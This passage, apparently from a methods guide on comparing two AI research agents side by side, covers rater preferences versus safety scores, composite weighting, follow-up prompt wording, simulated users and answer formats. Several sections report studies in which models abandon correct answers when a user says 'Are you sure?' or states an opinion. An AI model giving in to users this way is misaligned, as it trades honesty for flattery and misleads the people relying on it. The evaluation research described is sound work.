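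Hard questions affect preference and failure rates differently. If both answers to a question are bad, both fail, but one still wins the comparison. A model tested only on electrocardiograms could therefore win most of its comparisons while failing on most questions, and one tested only on reproductive health could do the reverse. Preference and failure rates would then disagree even if every clinician chose the safer answer. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge the uneven task mix and warn against reading their results as a safety ranking, but the uneven mix also weakens the comparison between preference and safety.

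### How often clinicians chose the less accurate answer

The researchers' second analysis avoids this problem by looking within each comparison. In 5,168 comparisons, the clinician who voted had also given both answers a complete set of scores. For these, the researchers calculated how often the chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one, which they call a contradiction, and how often it scored no higher, which they call non-informative. The non-informative share includes the contradictions, so subtracting the contradiction share from it gives the share of equal scores.

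| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasize that the chosen answer did not score higher on accuracy in 39 percent of votes, or on harmlessness in 46 percent, but in nearly all of those votes the clinician had scored the two answers equally. When the accuracy scores differed, the clinician chose the more accurate answer about 97 percent of the time (61.0 out of 63.1). For harmlessness the figure is 93 percent. In a fifth of comparisons the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety-related criteria. The contradiction measures can't distinguish comparisons where both answers were safe, and choosing the clearer one was sensible, from those where both were dangerous and the vote concealed a serious problem.

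These figures may also make clinicians look more careful than they were. Each clinician both voted and scored the answers, so one who liked an answer for its clarity may also have scored it as more accurate. This halo effect would keep contradictions rare even if the chosen answers contained more errors. Clinicians also agreed with each other less about accuracy than about harmlessness. The low contradiction rate shows that their votes usually matched their own judgments of accuracy, but those judgments could be wrong.

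The third analysis asks what best predicts a vote. The researchers fitted one model using only the differences in accuracy and harmlessness scores, which they call the safety signal. They fitted another using only what they call the surface signal, which consists of the answer's length and the clinicians' scores for clarity and completeness. They measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted model) / (log-likelihood of a model with no features)

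The score is 0 if the features don't help predict votes and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. The safety signal scored 0.551 and the surface signal 0.588. A third model, based on whether answers refused or told the user to seek further care, scored 0.0002. Surface features therefore account for 51.6 percent of the total and safety for 48.3 percent. A second version, which also breaks the results down by specialty, gives overall shares of 51.7 percent for surface features and 48.3 percent for safety, with a surface share of 66.4 percent in urology.

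The researchers conclude that surface features outweigh safety, but the shares they compare (0.551 and 0.588) come from models fitted separately, and the two signals overlap heavily. A model with all the features scored 0.731, far less than the sum of the two shares.

| What predicts the vote | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Surface features only, beyond safety scores | 0.731 − 0.551 = 0.180 |
| Safety scores only, beyond surface features | 0.731 − 0.588 = 0.143 |
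| Either one | 0.551 + 0.588 − 0.731 = 0.408 |

More than half of what the full model explains could be attributed either to accuracy and harmlessness or to clarity, completeness and length. An answer that omits a warning sign is both less complete and less safe, so treating completeness as a surface feature miscounts part of medical quality. The overlap could also come from a halo effect, in which a clinician's overall impression of an answer influences all its scores. Either way, the nearly even split does not show that clinicians ignore accuracy, because their accuracy and harmlessness scores predicted their votes very well. Adding clarity, completeness and length improved the prediction somewhat.

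The study shows that answers that win clinicians' votes can still be unsafe, so a study of medical agents has to report how often each agent's answers fail.

### Giving up accuracy knowingly

A rater might mistakenly pick a less accurate answer because its citations look impressive, but someone might also prefer a system they know is less accurate. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025), Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people to choose a system for an organization to use, based on descriptions that stated each system's accuracy. System A was correct in 75 percent of cases and fully transparent, System B was correct in 85 percent and partly transparent, and System C was correct in 95 percent and not transparent.

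About a third of the participants chose each of the three systems. This follows from the average choice, which was 1.99 with a standard deviation of 0.82 when the systems are numbered 1 to 3. So about two thirds accepted at least ten more errors per hundred cases in return for some transparency.

Each participant considered one of four uses. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.88 times as high for diagnosing an eye disease as for screening job applicants or scoring credit, and 1.67 times as high as for selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme. The researchers suggest that people see medical errors as more serious, and may doubt that they would understand a medical explanation. Participants more inclined to trust technology tended to choose accuracy, while those who enjoyed exploring technical systems tended to choose transparency. A panel's make-up could therefore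 affect how much it values each criterion, even if everyone agreed about the facts.

Half of the participants read accuracy rates and half read the equivalent error rates, such as a 5 percent error rate instead of 95 percent accuracy. The wording had no significant effect on which system they chose, but people who read accuracy rates considered their chosen system more competent and trusted it more. Wording can evidently change how accurate a system seems even when the figures are equivalent.

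The choice was hypothetical, and most participants were members of the public recruited online rather than people who buy such systems. Transparency in the study meant being able to understand how a system reaches its decisions, whereas in a research report it means being able to check the sources. A job applicant can't look up whether a rejection was correct, so an explanation may be their only protection. A reader who can check a report's claims may be able to correct its errors, so this kind of transparency can improve accuracy.

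### When people prefer the more considerate agent

Good performance can also conflict with a good experience. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 287 people play a game in which a person and an AI agent team up to catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. Each person played a round with each of two agents, answered questions about them and had to pick the one they preferred. They did this once with at most five targets on the screen and once with at most fifteen.

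The researchers built five agents from the same planning program. Ignorant went after the most valuable targets regardless of what the person was doing. Omit also went after the most valuable targets but skipped any the person was about to catch. The other three were variations on Omit. Divide stayed in the half of the screen away from the person, Delay paused before choosing its next target, and Bottom-Feeder went after the least valuable targets.

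With few targets, teams scored highest with Ignorant and almost as high with Omit. With many targets, teams scored slightly higher with Omit, though the difference was too small to be conclusive. Yet players chose Ignorant in only 20 percent of its pairings with few targets and 23 percent with many, compared with 65 and 62 percent for Omit.

Neither the player's score nor the agent's did much to predict which agent a player preferred. The better predictors were how equal the two scores were and, when targets were scarce, how often the agent took a target the player was chasing. Players wrote that the considerate agents felt like teammates and that the Ignorant agent felt like a competitor. Falling behind the agent also bothered them more than getting ahead of it.

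The players' preferences would therefore have been a poor guide to which agent scored the most points. But the players were not necessarily mistaken, because they cared about taking part as well as the score. Omit did well on both counts, so the conflict is avoidable. The panel in the invented study read only finished reports, so it could not have noticed this kind of difference. When the panel voted on experience, a pleasant report might have hidden weak research.

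### Where accuracy and transparency disagree in the invented study

In the invented study, P led on accuracy and Q led on transparency, but the totals did not show whether the two leads came from the same comparisons. A cross-tabulation shows this by counting each combination of answers.

| Accuracy (invented study) | Transparency: P | Transparency: Q | Transparency: neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
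| P | 8 | 15 | 4 | 27 |
| Q | 3 | 14 | 1 | 18 |
| Neither | 3 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 36 | 10 | 60 |

Experts named a winner on both criteria in 40 comparisons (8 + 15 + 3 + 14). In 22 of these they named the same agent twice, and in 18, or 45 percent, they named different ones. Even if the two sets of answers had nothing to do with each other, about 19 of the 40 would be expected to match, given how often experts chose each agent:

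(23 × 11 + 17 × 29) / 40 = 18.65

In the 40 comparisons with a winner on both accuracy and transparency, P won 23 on accuracy and 11 on transparency, while Q won 17 and 29. If the two votes were unrelated, the same agent would be expected to win both in about 19 comparisons, and it did so in 22. This is reassuring about the halo effect, because experts who gave every vote to the agent they liked best would have produced far more matches. Transparency was also a poor guide to accuracy. Of the 29 comparisons that Q won on transparency, Q was more accurate in 14 and P in 15.

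The largest group of conflicts is those 15 comparisons in which experts found P more accurate and Q more transparent. There are at least two possible reasons. P may have made fewer errors while showing little of its work. Or both agents may have made similar errors, but experts found more of Q's because its links took them straight to the evidence. In the second case, Q lost accuracy votes because it was transparent, and P's lead on accuracy overstates the real difference.

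The group could tell these apart by having someone check the same number of claims in both outputs against sources found independently of the agents' citations. If P has fewer errors in those 15 comparisons, its lead is real.

Q won on accuracy and P on transparency in only three comparisons, too few to interpret. The 15 comparisons in which experts named no accuracy winner are more useful. Q received seven transparency votes in these. If the experts thought both outputs were correct, those votes are good reasons to prefer Q, because choosing it would not reduce accuracy. If both outputs were wrong, Q's advantage may only be that its readers are more likely to notice the errors.

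### What a single score hides

It is tempting to average the three criteria and announce one winner. With equal weights, the composite of the win differences in the invented study is

(15 − 36.7 + 18.3) / 3 = −1.1 points

The experts clearly preferred Q on transparency and leaned towards P on the other two criteria, but the composite is almost a tie, with Q very slightly ahead. A reader who saw only the composite might conclude that the experts could hardly tell the agents apart.

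The same thing happens within individual comparisons. Suppose the group scores each answer +1 for P, −1 for Q and 0 for neither, and adds the accuracy and transparency scores. The total is zero in 23 comparisons. The expert answered "neither" to both questions in only five of them. In the other 18, the expert chose one agent for accuracy and the other for transparency, and the group could learn most about the trade-off from these comparisons.

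The winner also depends on the weights.

| Accuracy | Transparency | Experience | Composite (invented study) | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | One third | −1.1 | Q |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | +2.9 | P |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | +5.3 | P |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | −5.0 | Q |

If transparency gets more than about 31 percent of the weight, and accuracy and experience split the rest equally, Q is ahead. If transparency gets less, P is ahead. Anyone who chooses the weights after seeing the votes can therefore choose the winner. Equal weights are also a decision about what matters, so they don't avoid the problem, and they may count one impression twice. If an expert's votes on accuracy and experience both come from how well P's report reads, good writing gets two thirds of the weight.

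A composite score still has the weakness that every vote counts the same. One expert may vote for P on accuracy because Q gives a wrong drug dose, and another because Q misspells an author's name. Changing the weight given to accuracy cannot correct for this.

Weights are easier to defend when the group sets them before anyone votes and bases them on what its users need. Hunsicker and colleagues' results suggest that people would want different weights for medicine and for hiring. A group buying one agent for both would do better to calculate a separate composite score for each than to use an average that suits neither.

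Sometimes the group can avoid arbitrary weights by measuring how accuracy and transparency together affect a result it cares about, such as the number of errors that end up in its work. Suppose one agent gets 5 claims in 100 wrong but cites so poorly that readers catch only one error, leaving 4. A second, less accurate agent gets 8 wrong, but its citations are so easy to follow that readers catch 5, leaving 3. If readers are too busy to check anything, the second agent leaves 8 errors and the first leaves 5. The right weight for transparency therefore depends on how often readers will use it to check claims, which the group can ask about or observe.

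A weighted average also assumes that a strong result on one criterion can make up for a weak one on another. That is acceptable for clarity and brevity, but clarity cannot make up for a dangerous drug dose. When errors could be this serious, the group can first reject any agent that makes too many of them, then compare the rest on transparency and experience. The limit has to be based on a count of errors, not on accuracy votes.

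Elhassan and colleagues prioritized safety differently. They reversed a clinician's vote if the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on accuracy or harmlessness, then recalculated the ranking, and several models changed places. Reversing these votes makes the ranking more consistent with the clinicians' safety scores, but it can't correct an error that the clinician overlooked, and it doesn't help when both answers are dangerous.

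A composite is safest when every reasonable set of weights gives the same winner, but then the separate results would show the same thing. In the invented study the three results disagree, so the group should publish them and the cross-tabulation alongside any composite. It should also report how few votes would change the composite's winner. With half the weight on accuracy and a quarter on each of the other criteria, P leads by 2.9 points, but Q would lead if two of the 27 accuracy votes for P had gone to Q instead.

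## Wording the prompts and follow-ups sent to both agents

Researchers usually send both agents the same words, so that any difference between the outputs comes from the agents. This works for the first prompt, because both agents start from the same point. By the second prompt, each agent has given its own answer, and one may have already provided what the researchers ask for next while the other has not. Researchers can avoid this problem by judging only first answers, as Feng and colleagues did, but they then learn nothing about how the agents respond to questions about their work.

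### The opening prompt

Even the first prompt can suit one agent better than the other. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 58 recorded programming sessions with five models, using a language model to play each programmer. On the 26 tasks with a detailed opening request, GPT-6 Sol ranked first and Claude Opus 5.5 third. On the 32 with a brief request, they swapped places. With detailed requests, the models met similar numbers of the programmer's goals, but the GPT models needed fewer messages. With brief requests, the Claude models met more goals. The two groups contained different tasks, and each model attempted each task only once, so some of the reversal could be chance. Still, the agent that wins a comparison using long, complete prompts may not be the better one for people who type one line.

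Agents can do much worse when the details arrive over several turns. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) tested shopping agents on simulated customers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 percent of the time when it received all of a customer's preferences at the start. When it had to learn them over five turns, the customer ended up with the right item only 27.6 percent of the time. In some of these failures, the agent recommended the right item but the customer did not recognize it, so the agent's search accounts for only part of the drop.

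The position of an instruction can matter too. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) had users object to a model's correct answers, and moved an instruction about the format of the reply from the objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, one small model (Qwen2.5-3B) then gave in 19.0 percentage points more often, while another (Qwen3-4B) gave in 7.8 points less often. The instruction's wording also changed slightly, so its position may not explain the whole difference.

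### Four ways to continue the conversation

After the first answers, researchers can continue the conversation in four ways.

| Method | What the agents receive | What it controls | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted follow-up | The same words, written in advance | Wording, number of turns and the rater's skill at asking questions | Any response to what each agent wrote |
| Free follow-up | Whatever the rater types | Very little, but the conversation resembles real use | Comparability between agents and between raters |
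| Follow-up adapted by rule | A prepared message that depends on what the answer contains | The purpose of each message | Identical treatment of the two agents |
| Simulated user | Messages from a language model playing a user | The user's goal and knowledge, over as many runs as needed | Resemblance to real people |

A script needs the fewest resources and is the easiest method for others to repeat, but its messages may not fit. For example, a programmer's recorded complaint that an agent saved its changes too early makes no sense if the new agent waits. Kim and colleagues compared their new simulator with an earlier one that could choose when to send the programmer's recorded messages but had to keep to their content. When the new agent departed from the recording, the earlier simulator often had nothing suitable to send. In 96 percent of its replays, it let the agent carry on at least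 once where the real programmer had stepped in, compared with 6 percent for the new simulator. However, in about half of its replays, the new simulator asked for extra work the programmer had never requested.

Free follow-ups let an expert pursue whatever looks doubtful. But an expert who distrusts P may question it harder, which gives P a more difficult test. Having the expert send both agents the same message only partly solves this, because the message will usually respond to one agent's answer. The results also depend on who is typing. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in the United States used the same customer service agent, built on GPT-4o. It completed 50.6 percent of the tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

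Rules are a compromise. A researcher might write, "If the agent asked a question, give the prepared answer. If it cited nothing, ask for its sources. Otherwise, end the conversation." Each message now fits, but an agent that left out its sources gets a second chance to supply them. The study can correct for this by counting the follow-ups each agent needed. Kim and colleagues do so by multiplying the share of goals met by

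(n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

where n_real is the number of messages the real user sent after the opening request and n_sim is the number the simulated user sent. If the real user sent four and the new agent needed nine, its score is halved. The same correction could work for messages sent by rule, with a fixed number in place of n_real.

### Simulated users and real ones

Researchers can run simulated users hundreds of times, but the choice of simulator affects the result. When *UserProxyBench* (2026) changed only the model playing the user, a GPT-5.5 agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. Seshadri and colleagues found a smaller range, from 67.0 to 75.9 percent of tasks completed.

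They also compared simulated users with real ones. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks it had failed in all five runs with a simulated user, and only 39.0 percent of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five. Five runs are a rough measure of difficulty, so some tasks would have moved towards the average if repeated, even with the same simulated user. But simulated users were also more polite than real ones and asked more questions.

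People and simulated users also tend to reveal what they want differently. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by people with 1,856 by simulated users, on tasks such as planning a trip. People more often built up a plan step by step, while simulated users more often asked for the whole plan at once. If agents rank differently on brief and detailed requests, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest, this difference alone could change which agent ranks first.

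A simulated user can behave broadly like a real one yet make different specific choices. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, recruited 40 people to shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then created a simulated "twin" of each. The twins took a similar number of turns and usually made the same decision about whether to buy, but only about 2 percent of pairs chose the same product. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) likewise concluded that the models it tested could not replace people in measuring how much users rely on AI.

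The most serious fault in a side-by-side study would be a simulated user that favours one agent. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately created this fault by telling simulated users to excuse a chosen agent's errors and praise it more warmly. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of three existing sets of tests for simulators detected it. The researchers also warn that if a simulated user's profile is based on a recorded conversation in which the original user was annoyed with a poor agent, the simulated user may stay annoyed with a good one.

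Favouritism could also arise when one model plays both the agent and its user. In *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each of the 23 model configurations played both the scientific agent and the researcher it was helping, so a low score could come from a weak agent or an unhelpful researcher. A study of two agents can avoid this by using the same simulated user for both and hiding which agent it is talking to.

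People can still judge agents when a simulated user writes the messages. Kim and colleagues asked 16 programmers to read replays of their own sessions with three unnamed agents. The programmers said that 49 percent of the simulated messages sounded like them, 38 percent partly did and 13 percent did not. After reading the replays, 14 of the 16 ranked the agents differently than they had predicted.

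### How a neutral follow-up can favour one agent

Suppose an expert in the invented study asks P and Q whether drug A lowers blood pressure more than drug B in people over 70. Both agents correctly answer that it does. P gives only its conclusion. Q also names the two trials it relied on and mentions that one excluded people with kidney disease. The two answers are equally accurate, but Q's is more transparent.

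The script's next line is "How did you get that?" P now names the two trials and the limitation that Q had already given, while Q rewords its earlier explanation. An expert who judges the whole conversation sees two agents that disclosed the same facts, and may find Q repetitive. The follow-up has therefore narrowed a real gap in transparency. Only Q offered its sources unprompted, which matters to readers who would never have asked.

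Now suppose the expert instead asks, "Are you sure?" P takes this as disagreement, so it apologizes and says the drugs work about equally well. Q points to its trials and keeps its answer. Q now wins on accuracy, although both agents were right until the expert asked. Both phrasings in this invented conversation are neutral, and both agents receive the same words, but the first phrasing helps P and the second helps Q.

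P's retraction is a real fault, and people who often question an agent's answers would want to know about it. But it would be wrong to report the win as evidence that Q does more accurate research.

Other bland follow-ups can have similar effects. "Tell me more" lets an agent with a thin first answer fill the gaps, while an agent with a complete answer can only pad it. It also favours whichever agent writes more, if raters like long answers. "Thanks, please continue" doesn't answer an agent that has asked whether the patients have kidney disease. That agent has to guess anyway and has used up a turn asking, which puts it at a disadvantage to an agent that guessed at the start.

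Supplying a prepared answer to every such question would be too generous, because real users can't always answer. Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and state their preferences on ten features, such as neckline and material. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once instead of stating a preference. They could then state one in 85 percent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 percent after an explanation. An agent that explains why its question matters may help a real user more than one that just asks, but a script that gives both agents full answers would hide the difference.

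### What happens after "Are you sure?"

The effect of a mild challenge is the best studied of these problems. In 2023, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, in *Are You Sure?*, introduced the FlipFlop experiment, in which a language model answers a question, the user challenges it without giving a reason, and the model answers again. They tested ten models on seven tasks with five challenges, and found that the models changed 46 percent of their answers and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percent. Accuracy fell by 8.1 points when the challenge was "Are you sure?" but by 22.9 points when it was "I don't think so, are you sure?"

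Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six later models, including OpenAI's o3, to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Following up with "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer" changed only 4 to 11 percent of their judgments. The tasks were different, so this doesn't prove that models have become less likely to change their answers when questioned.

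When comparing two agents, the differences between models matter more than the average. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, then tried two challenges separately on the same first answers. The table shows how many correct answers three of the models gave.

| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
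|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost the same number of correct answers at first. After the follow-up "Are you sure?", Claude had about twice as many correct answers as GPT-5.2, but after "You are wrong!", GPT-5.2 had more than twice as many as Claude. Researchers who used only one of these follow-ups would have declared a clear winner, and the winner would have depended on which one they chose.

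Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar pattern in newer models with a better control. A model may change its answer simply because someone asked again, so they also ran each conversation without the challenge and subtracted the changes that still occurred. They used 240 moral questions and two kinds of challenge, in which the user either stated the opposite opinion or disputed the answer without offering an opinion. For GPT-5 mini, a fairly confident opinion raised the share of changed answers by 38.1 percentage points over the control, but a hedged dispute raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7. Across ten models, the average correlation between the rankings from the two kinds of challenge was −0.01, so a model's rank on one kind did not help predict its rank on the other.

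This is a problem for scripts that leave out beliefs, urgency and frustration to stay neutral. Real users often say what they think, and a script without opinions would have missed GPT-5 mini's main weakness. Huang and Zhang tested insults but not urgency. Insults swayed the models less than polite disputes did, but the models ranked in much the same order.

A changed answer can also be an improvement. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its working in 15 percent of replies without a challenge and in 70 to 91 percent after most of the polite challenges. Of the replies with working, 85 to 94 percent reached the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often gave in to the challenge. When the user stated a fairly confident opinion, it switched sides in 98 percent of the replies that showed no working.

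Whether a challenge helps overall depends on how often the agent was right to begin with. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule. Suppose an agent is right a share a of the time, corrects a share c of its wrong answers when challenged, and abandons a share k of its right ones. The change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

so the challenge helps only if a is below c / (c + k). Lee tested small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and found that the permitted length of the reply could decide the outcome. With at most 96 tokens (word fragments), Qwen3-4B corrected 12 percent of its wrong answers and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. With 1,024 tokens it corrected 43 percent, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A limit on reply length can therefore penalize an agent that needs space to check its work.

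The rule also means that a challenge can hide more than half of the difference between two agents, even if it affects both in the same way. Accuracy after the challenge is a + Δ, or c + (1 − c − k)a, so if two agents have the same c and k, the challenge multiplies the gap between them by 1 − c − k. With Qwen3-4B's rates for long replies (c = 0.43 and k = 0.14), that is 0.43, and agents that were right 80 and 60 percent of the time would end up at about 78 and 69 percent. The gap shrinks because the better agent has more correct answers to lose and fewer errors to fix.

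Lee's correction rates may not apply to factual questions. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found that small open models rarely corrected a wrong fact when the user just asked again. Of 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had already repeated once, only two were corrected when the user kept asking up to turn five, while telling the model the right answer corrected 75 to 95 percent. One likely reason is that a model can rework a calculation but can't recall a fact it never learned. In the follow-up, Tran also asked for a brief answer and told the model not to change it unless it was sure. A research agent can search again, so it might do better than either experiment suggests.

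A follow-up that contains a suggested answer mainly tests whether the agent will adopt that answer. Gupta and colleagues found that naming an answer made models 14 to 50 points more likely to give it.

### Which effects researchers have measured

All these experiments on challenges measured changes in answers. They show that the same words can affect two models very differently, but not how many raters would change their votes as a result. Accuracy probably does affect votes, since clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study almost always chose the answer they had scored as more accurate. An agent that retracts a correct answer should therefore lose votes, provided the raters know it was correct.

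Preference studies have measured how votes relate to an answer's length and citations, which indirectly supports the concern about "Tell me more." The other effects are inferences from how conversations work. For example, "How did you get that?" may narrow a gap in transparency, and a bland reply may put an agent that asked a question at a disadvantage. Researchers could test these effects by showing some raters only the first answers and others the whole conversation, then comparing the votes.

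### Wording the questions put to raters

The wording of the question that raters answer can also favour an agent. People may answer "Is P more accurate than Q?" and "Is Q more accurate than P?" differently, even though both involve the same comparison. In *Asking Comparative Questions*, Wänke, Schwarz and Noelle-Neumann (1995) showed that survey answers depend on which item the question names first and which it uses as the standard. Their explanation, which comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, is that people start with the features of the first item and check whether the second has them, so they pay less attention to features that only the second item has.

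If the question names P first, experts may think about P's clear conclusion and give little weight to Q's list of assumptions. Being named first can also hurt P if its most distinctive feature is an error, because the error gets the attention. Raters who have both outputs in front of them may be less susceptible than survey respondents working from memory, but that is a guess. Researchers can easily correct for this effect by asking "Which output is more accurate?" or by naming each agent first in half of the comparisons.

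When an AI model does the judging, its answers to yes/no questions can also shift towards "no" without a change of opinion. Huang and Zhang asked models whether an action was wrong and whether the same action was acceptable. A consistent judge would answer "yes" to exactly one. After a challenge, several models shifted towards "no" on both, so a study that used only one of the questions would have mistaken some of this shift for a change of opinion.

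After a follow-up, the question put to the experts also has to specify which part of the conversation to judge. In the invented conversation, P was right at first and wrong at the end. Two experts who agree on this could still vote differently on accuracy if one judges the first answer and the other judges the last.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to write several phrasings and send each to both agents. The result then doesn't depend on a single phrasing, but a small panel can't tell which phrasing helps which agent. With three phrasings, the invented study's 60 comparisons become 20 per phrasing. Even if every vote is decisive and independent, P's win rate on 20 comparisons has a standard error of about 11 points, and the difference between two phrasings has a standard error of about 16. The win rate would have to differ by about 31 points between two phrasings before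 the group could be confident of an effect.

The group can learn more and spend less by testing the wording before it recruits anyone. It can run each phrasing many times on both agents, along with a version that omits the follow-up line, and count how often each agent changes a correct answer or corrects a wrong one. This requires computing time and questions with known answers, but no votes.

Having experts judge the first answer and the whole conversation separately shows how the follow-up changed their votes. In the invented study, Q won transparency by 36 votes to 14. Suppose the group then sent "How did you get that?" and ten of Q's votes moved to P. The result would be 26 to 24, and readers who saw only the final votes would think the agents were about equally transparent. However, each expert has to judge everything twice, and may stick to the first vote to be consistent. Splitting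 the panel between the two stages avoids this but halves the number of experts judging each.

Follow-ups from real logs include the opinions, impatience and half-formed requests that researchers tend to leave out when they write their own. They also include private information, which someone has to remove, and complaints about what the original agent did. Researchers can keep messages that would make sense after almost any answer, such as "I thought drug B was stronger", and discard those that refer to a particular mistake. The remaining messages are then less typical of real conversations.

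Whichever method the group chooses, it can publish the exact script, including any rules, limits on reply length and formatting instructions. Readers can then see whether a follow-up named an answer or asked one agent for something the other had volunteered. But developers can train their agents on a published script, so a later study will need a new one, which will make its results harder to compare with the first.

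## Choosing between forced choice, ties and "neither"

If an expert comparing two outputs can only choose P or Q, they have to name one even when they find both equally accurate. A "neither" option lets that expert decline, but experts who found both outputs wrong or ran out of time to check can also choose it, and all three cases look the same in the results.

### Five answer formats

| Format | What the analyst learns | What the analyst loses |
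|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between P and Q | Which way each rater leans, even slightly | Whether the rater had a real preference, and whether either output was acceptable |
| One tie or "neither" option | How often raters declined to name a winner | Why they declined |
| Separate "both good" and "both bad" options | How often the agents succeed or fail together | Which of two good or two bad outputs was better |
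| A "cannot tell" option | How often raters lacked the knowledge, time or evidence to judge | A verdict on those comparisons, which may be the hardest ones |
| Five-point scale from "P much better" to "Q much better" | How large raters think the difference is | A common meaning for each point, since one rater's "better" may be another's "much better" |

Researchers can combine these formats. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of computer-generated speech in Indian languages, raters chose between A, B, "both good" and "both bad", first overall and then on six qualities. Researchers can also add a "cannot tell" option to any of the other formats.

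A five-point scale, which Feng and colleagues gave their physicians, requires researchers to decide how much each point is worth. *Before the Action* (2026), in which a language model compares sets of hypotheses, counts a large win as 1, a small win as 0.75, a tie as 0.5, a small loss as 0.25 and a large loss as 0. One large loss then cancels two small wins, because (0.75 + 0.75 + 0) / 3 = 0.5, the score for a tie. The researchers chose these values, and the votes can't show whether they are right. An analyst who doubts them can score each comparison as just a win, tie or loss.

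### The case for forcing a choice

Raters who feel undecided may still lean slightly towards the better output. If many of them do, their combined votes provide useful evidence that a tie option would lose. The clearest measurement of this comes from an AI judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026). The judge scored answers one at a time and used only about 20 different scores, so it often gave two answers the same score. When the researchers asked it to directly compare 3,662 tied pairs in which a reference measure preferred one answer, it named a winner 97.9 percent of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5 percent. People who declare a tie may have much weaker leanings, because they have already compared the two outputs side by side.

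A tie option also lets tired raters avoid making a choice. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, some annotators never declared a tie and one did so in 25.7 percent of comparisons. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the group's consensus, which the researchers took as a sign that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. But someone who declares many ties also supplies fewer votes for working out a ranking, so agreement might have fallen even if every tie was sincere. In the invented study, three experts who answered "neither" to all five accuracy questions could account for all fifteen "neither" answers.

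In *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) deliberately left out ties. They had 194 designers, developers and other professionals make a total of 4,075 comparisons of websites and apps built by ten AI tools. Participants answered "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" by choosing one of two buttons. A forced choice suits this question better than one about accuracy because even a slight professional preference answers it, whereas someone unsure of a fact would only be guessing.

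Designers had to vote for one project even when they would have delivered neither. The top tool won 67.5 percent of its comparisons, but that figure doesn't show how often its work was good enough for a client. Jung and colleagues therefore describe their results as relative rankings and don't claim that the tools match professional designers.

### How forcing a choice can change the winner

Research on consumers suggests that undecided raters don't split in the same proportions as everyone else, so forcing them to choose can skew the results. In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), Dhar and Simonson found that letting people choose nothing reduced the relative share of options that were average on every feature. An average option is a safe pick for people who are unsure but have to choose, so it loses more support than its rivals do when people can decline.

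*Coping with Ambivalence* (Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar, 2002) found a related effect across six studies. When a neutral answer was removed, people tended to favour whichever option was better on the more important attribute. An expert torn between P's accuracy and Q's transparency might answer "neither" when asked which output is better overall, but choose P if forced, because accuracy seems more important. Several such experts could give P a clear lead that would not appear with a "neither" option. A question about accuracy alone leaves less to trade off, but an expert may still have to weigh one serious error against several small ones.

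Adding the option may affect even raters who never use it. Parker and Schrift (2011) argue in *Rejectable Choice Sets* that the presence of a no-choice option changes how people decide. If so, two studies with different formats could get different results even if every rater names a winner. All this evidence concerns consumer decisions, and the effects may be smaller when experts judge research reports on a defined criterion.

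Raters may also pick a winner between two bad answers even when they can call a tie. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 language models, now dated, in ten Indian languages. Raters could choose either response or a tie, with one option covering both "equally good" and "equally bad". Annotators also checked individual answers for hallucinations. When both answers contained them, people still picked a winner in 53 percent of comparisons, and a GPT-4 judge did so in 87 percent.

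Some of those choices were probably reasonable, since annotators were asked which response was better, not which was more accurate, and one answer may have contained a smaller error or been more useful in other ways. But annotators also said that comparing answers was quicker than assessing them individually, which required online searches to find hallucinations. Some may have picked a winner without noticing that both answers were wrong. Without the tie option, they would have had to pick a winner in the remaining 47 percent of these comparisons too.

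### What a "neither" vote can mean

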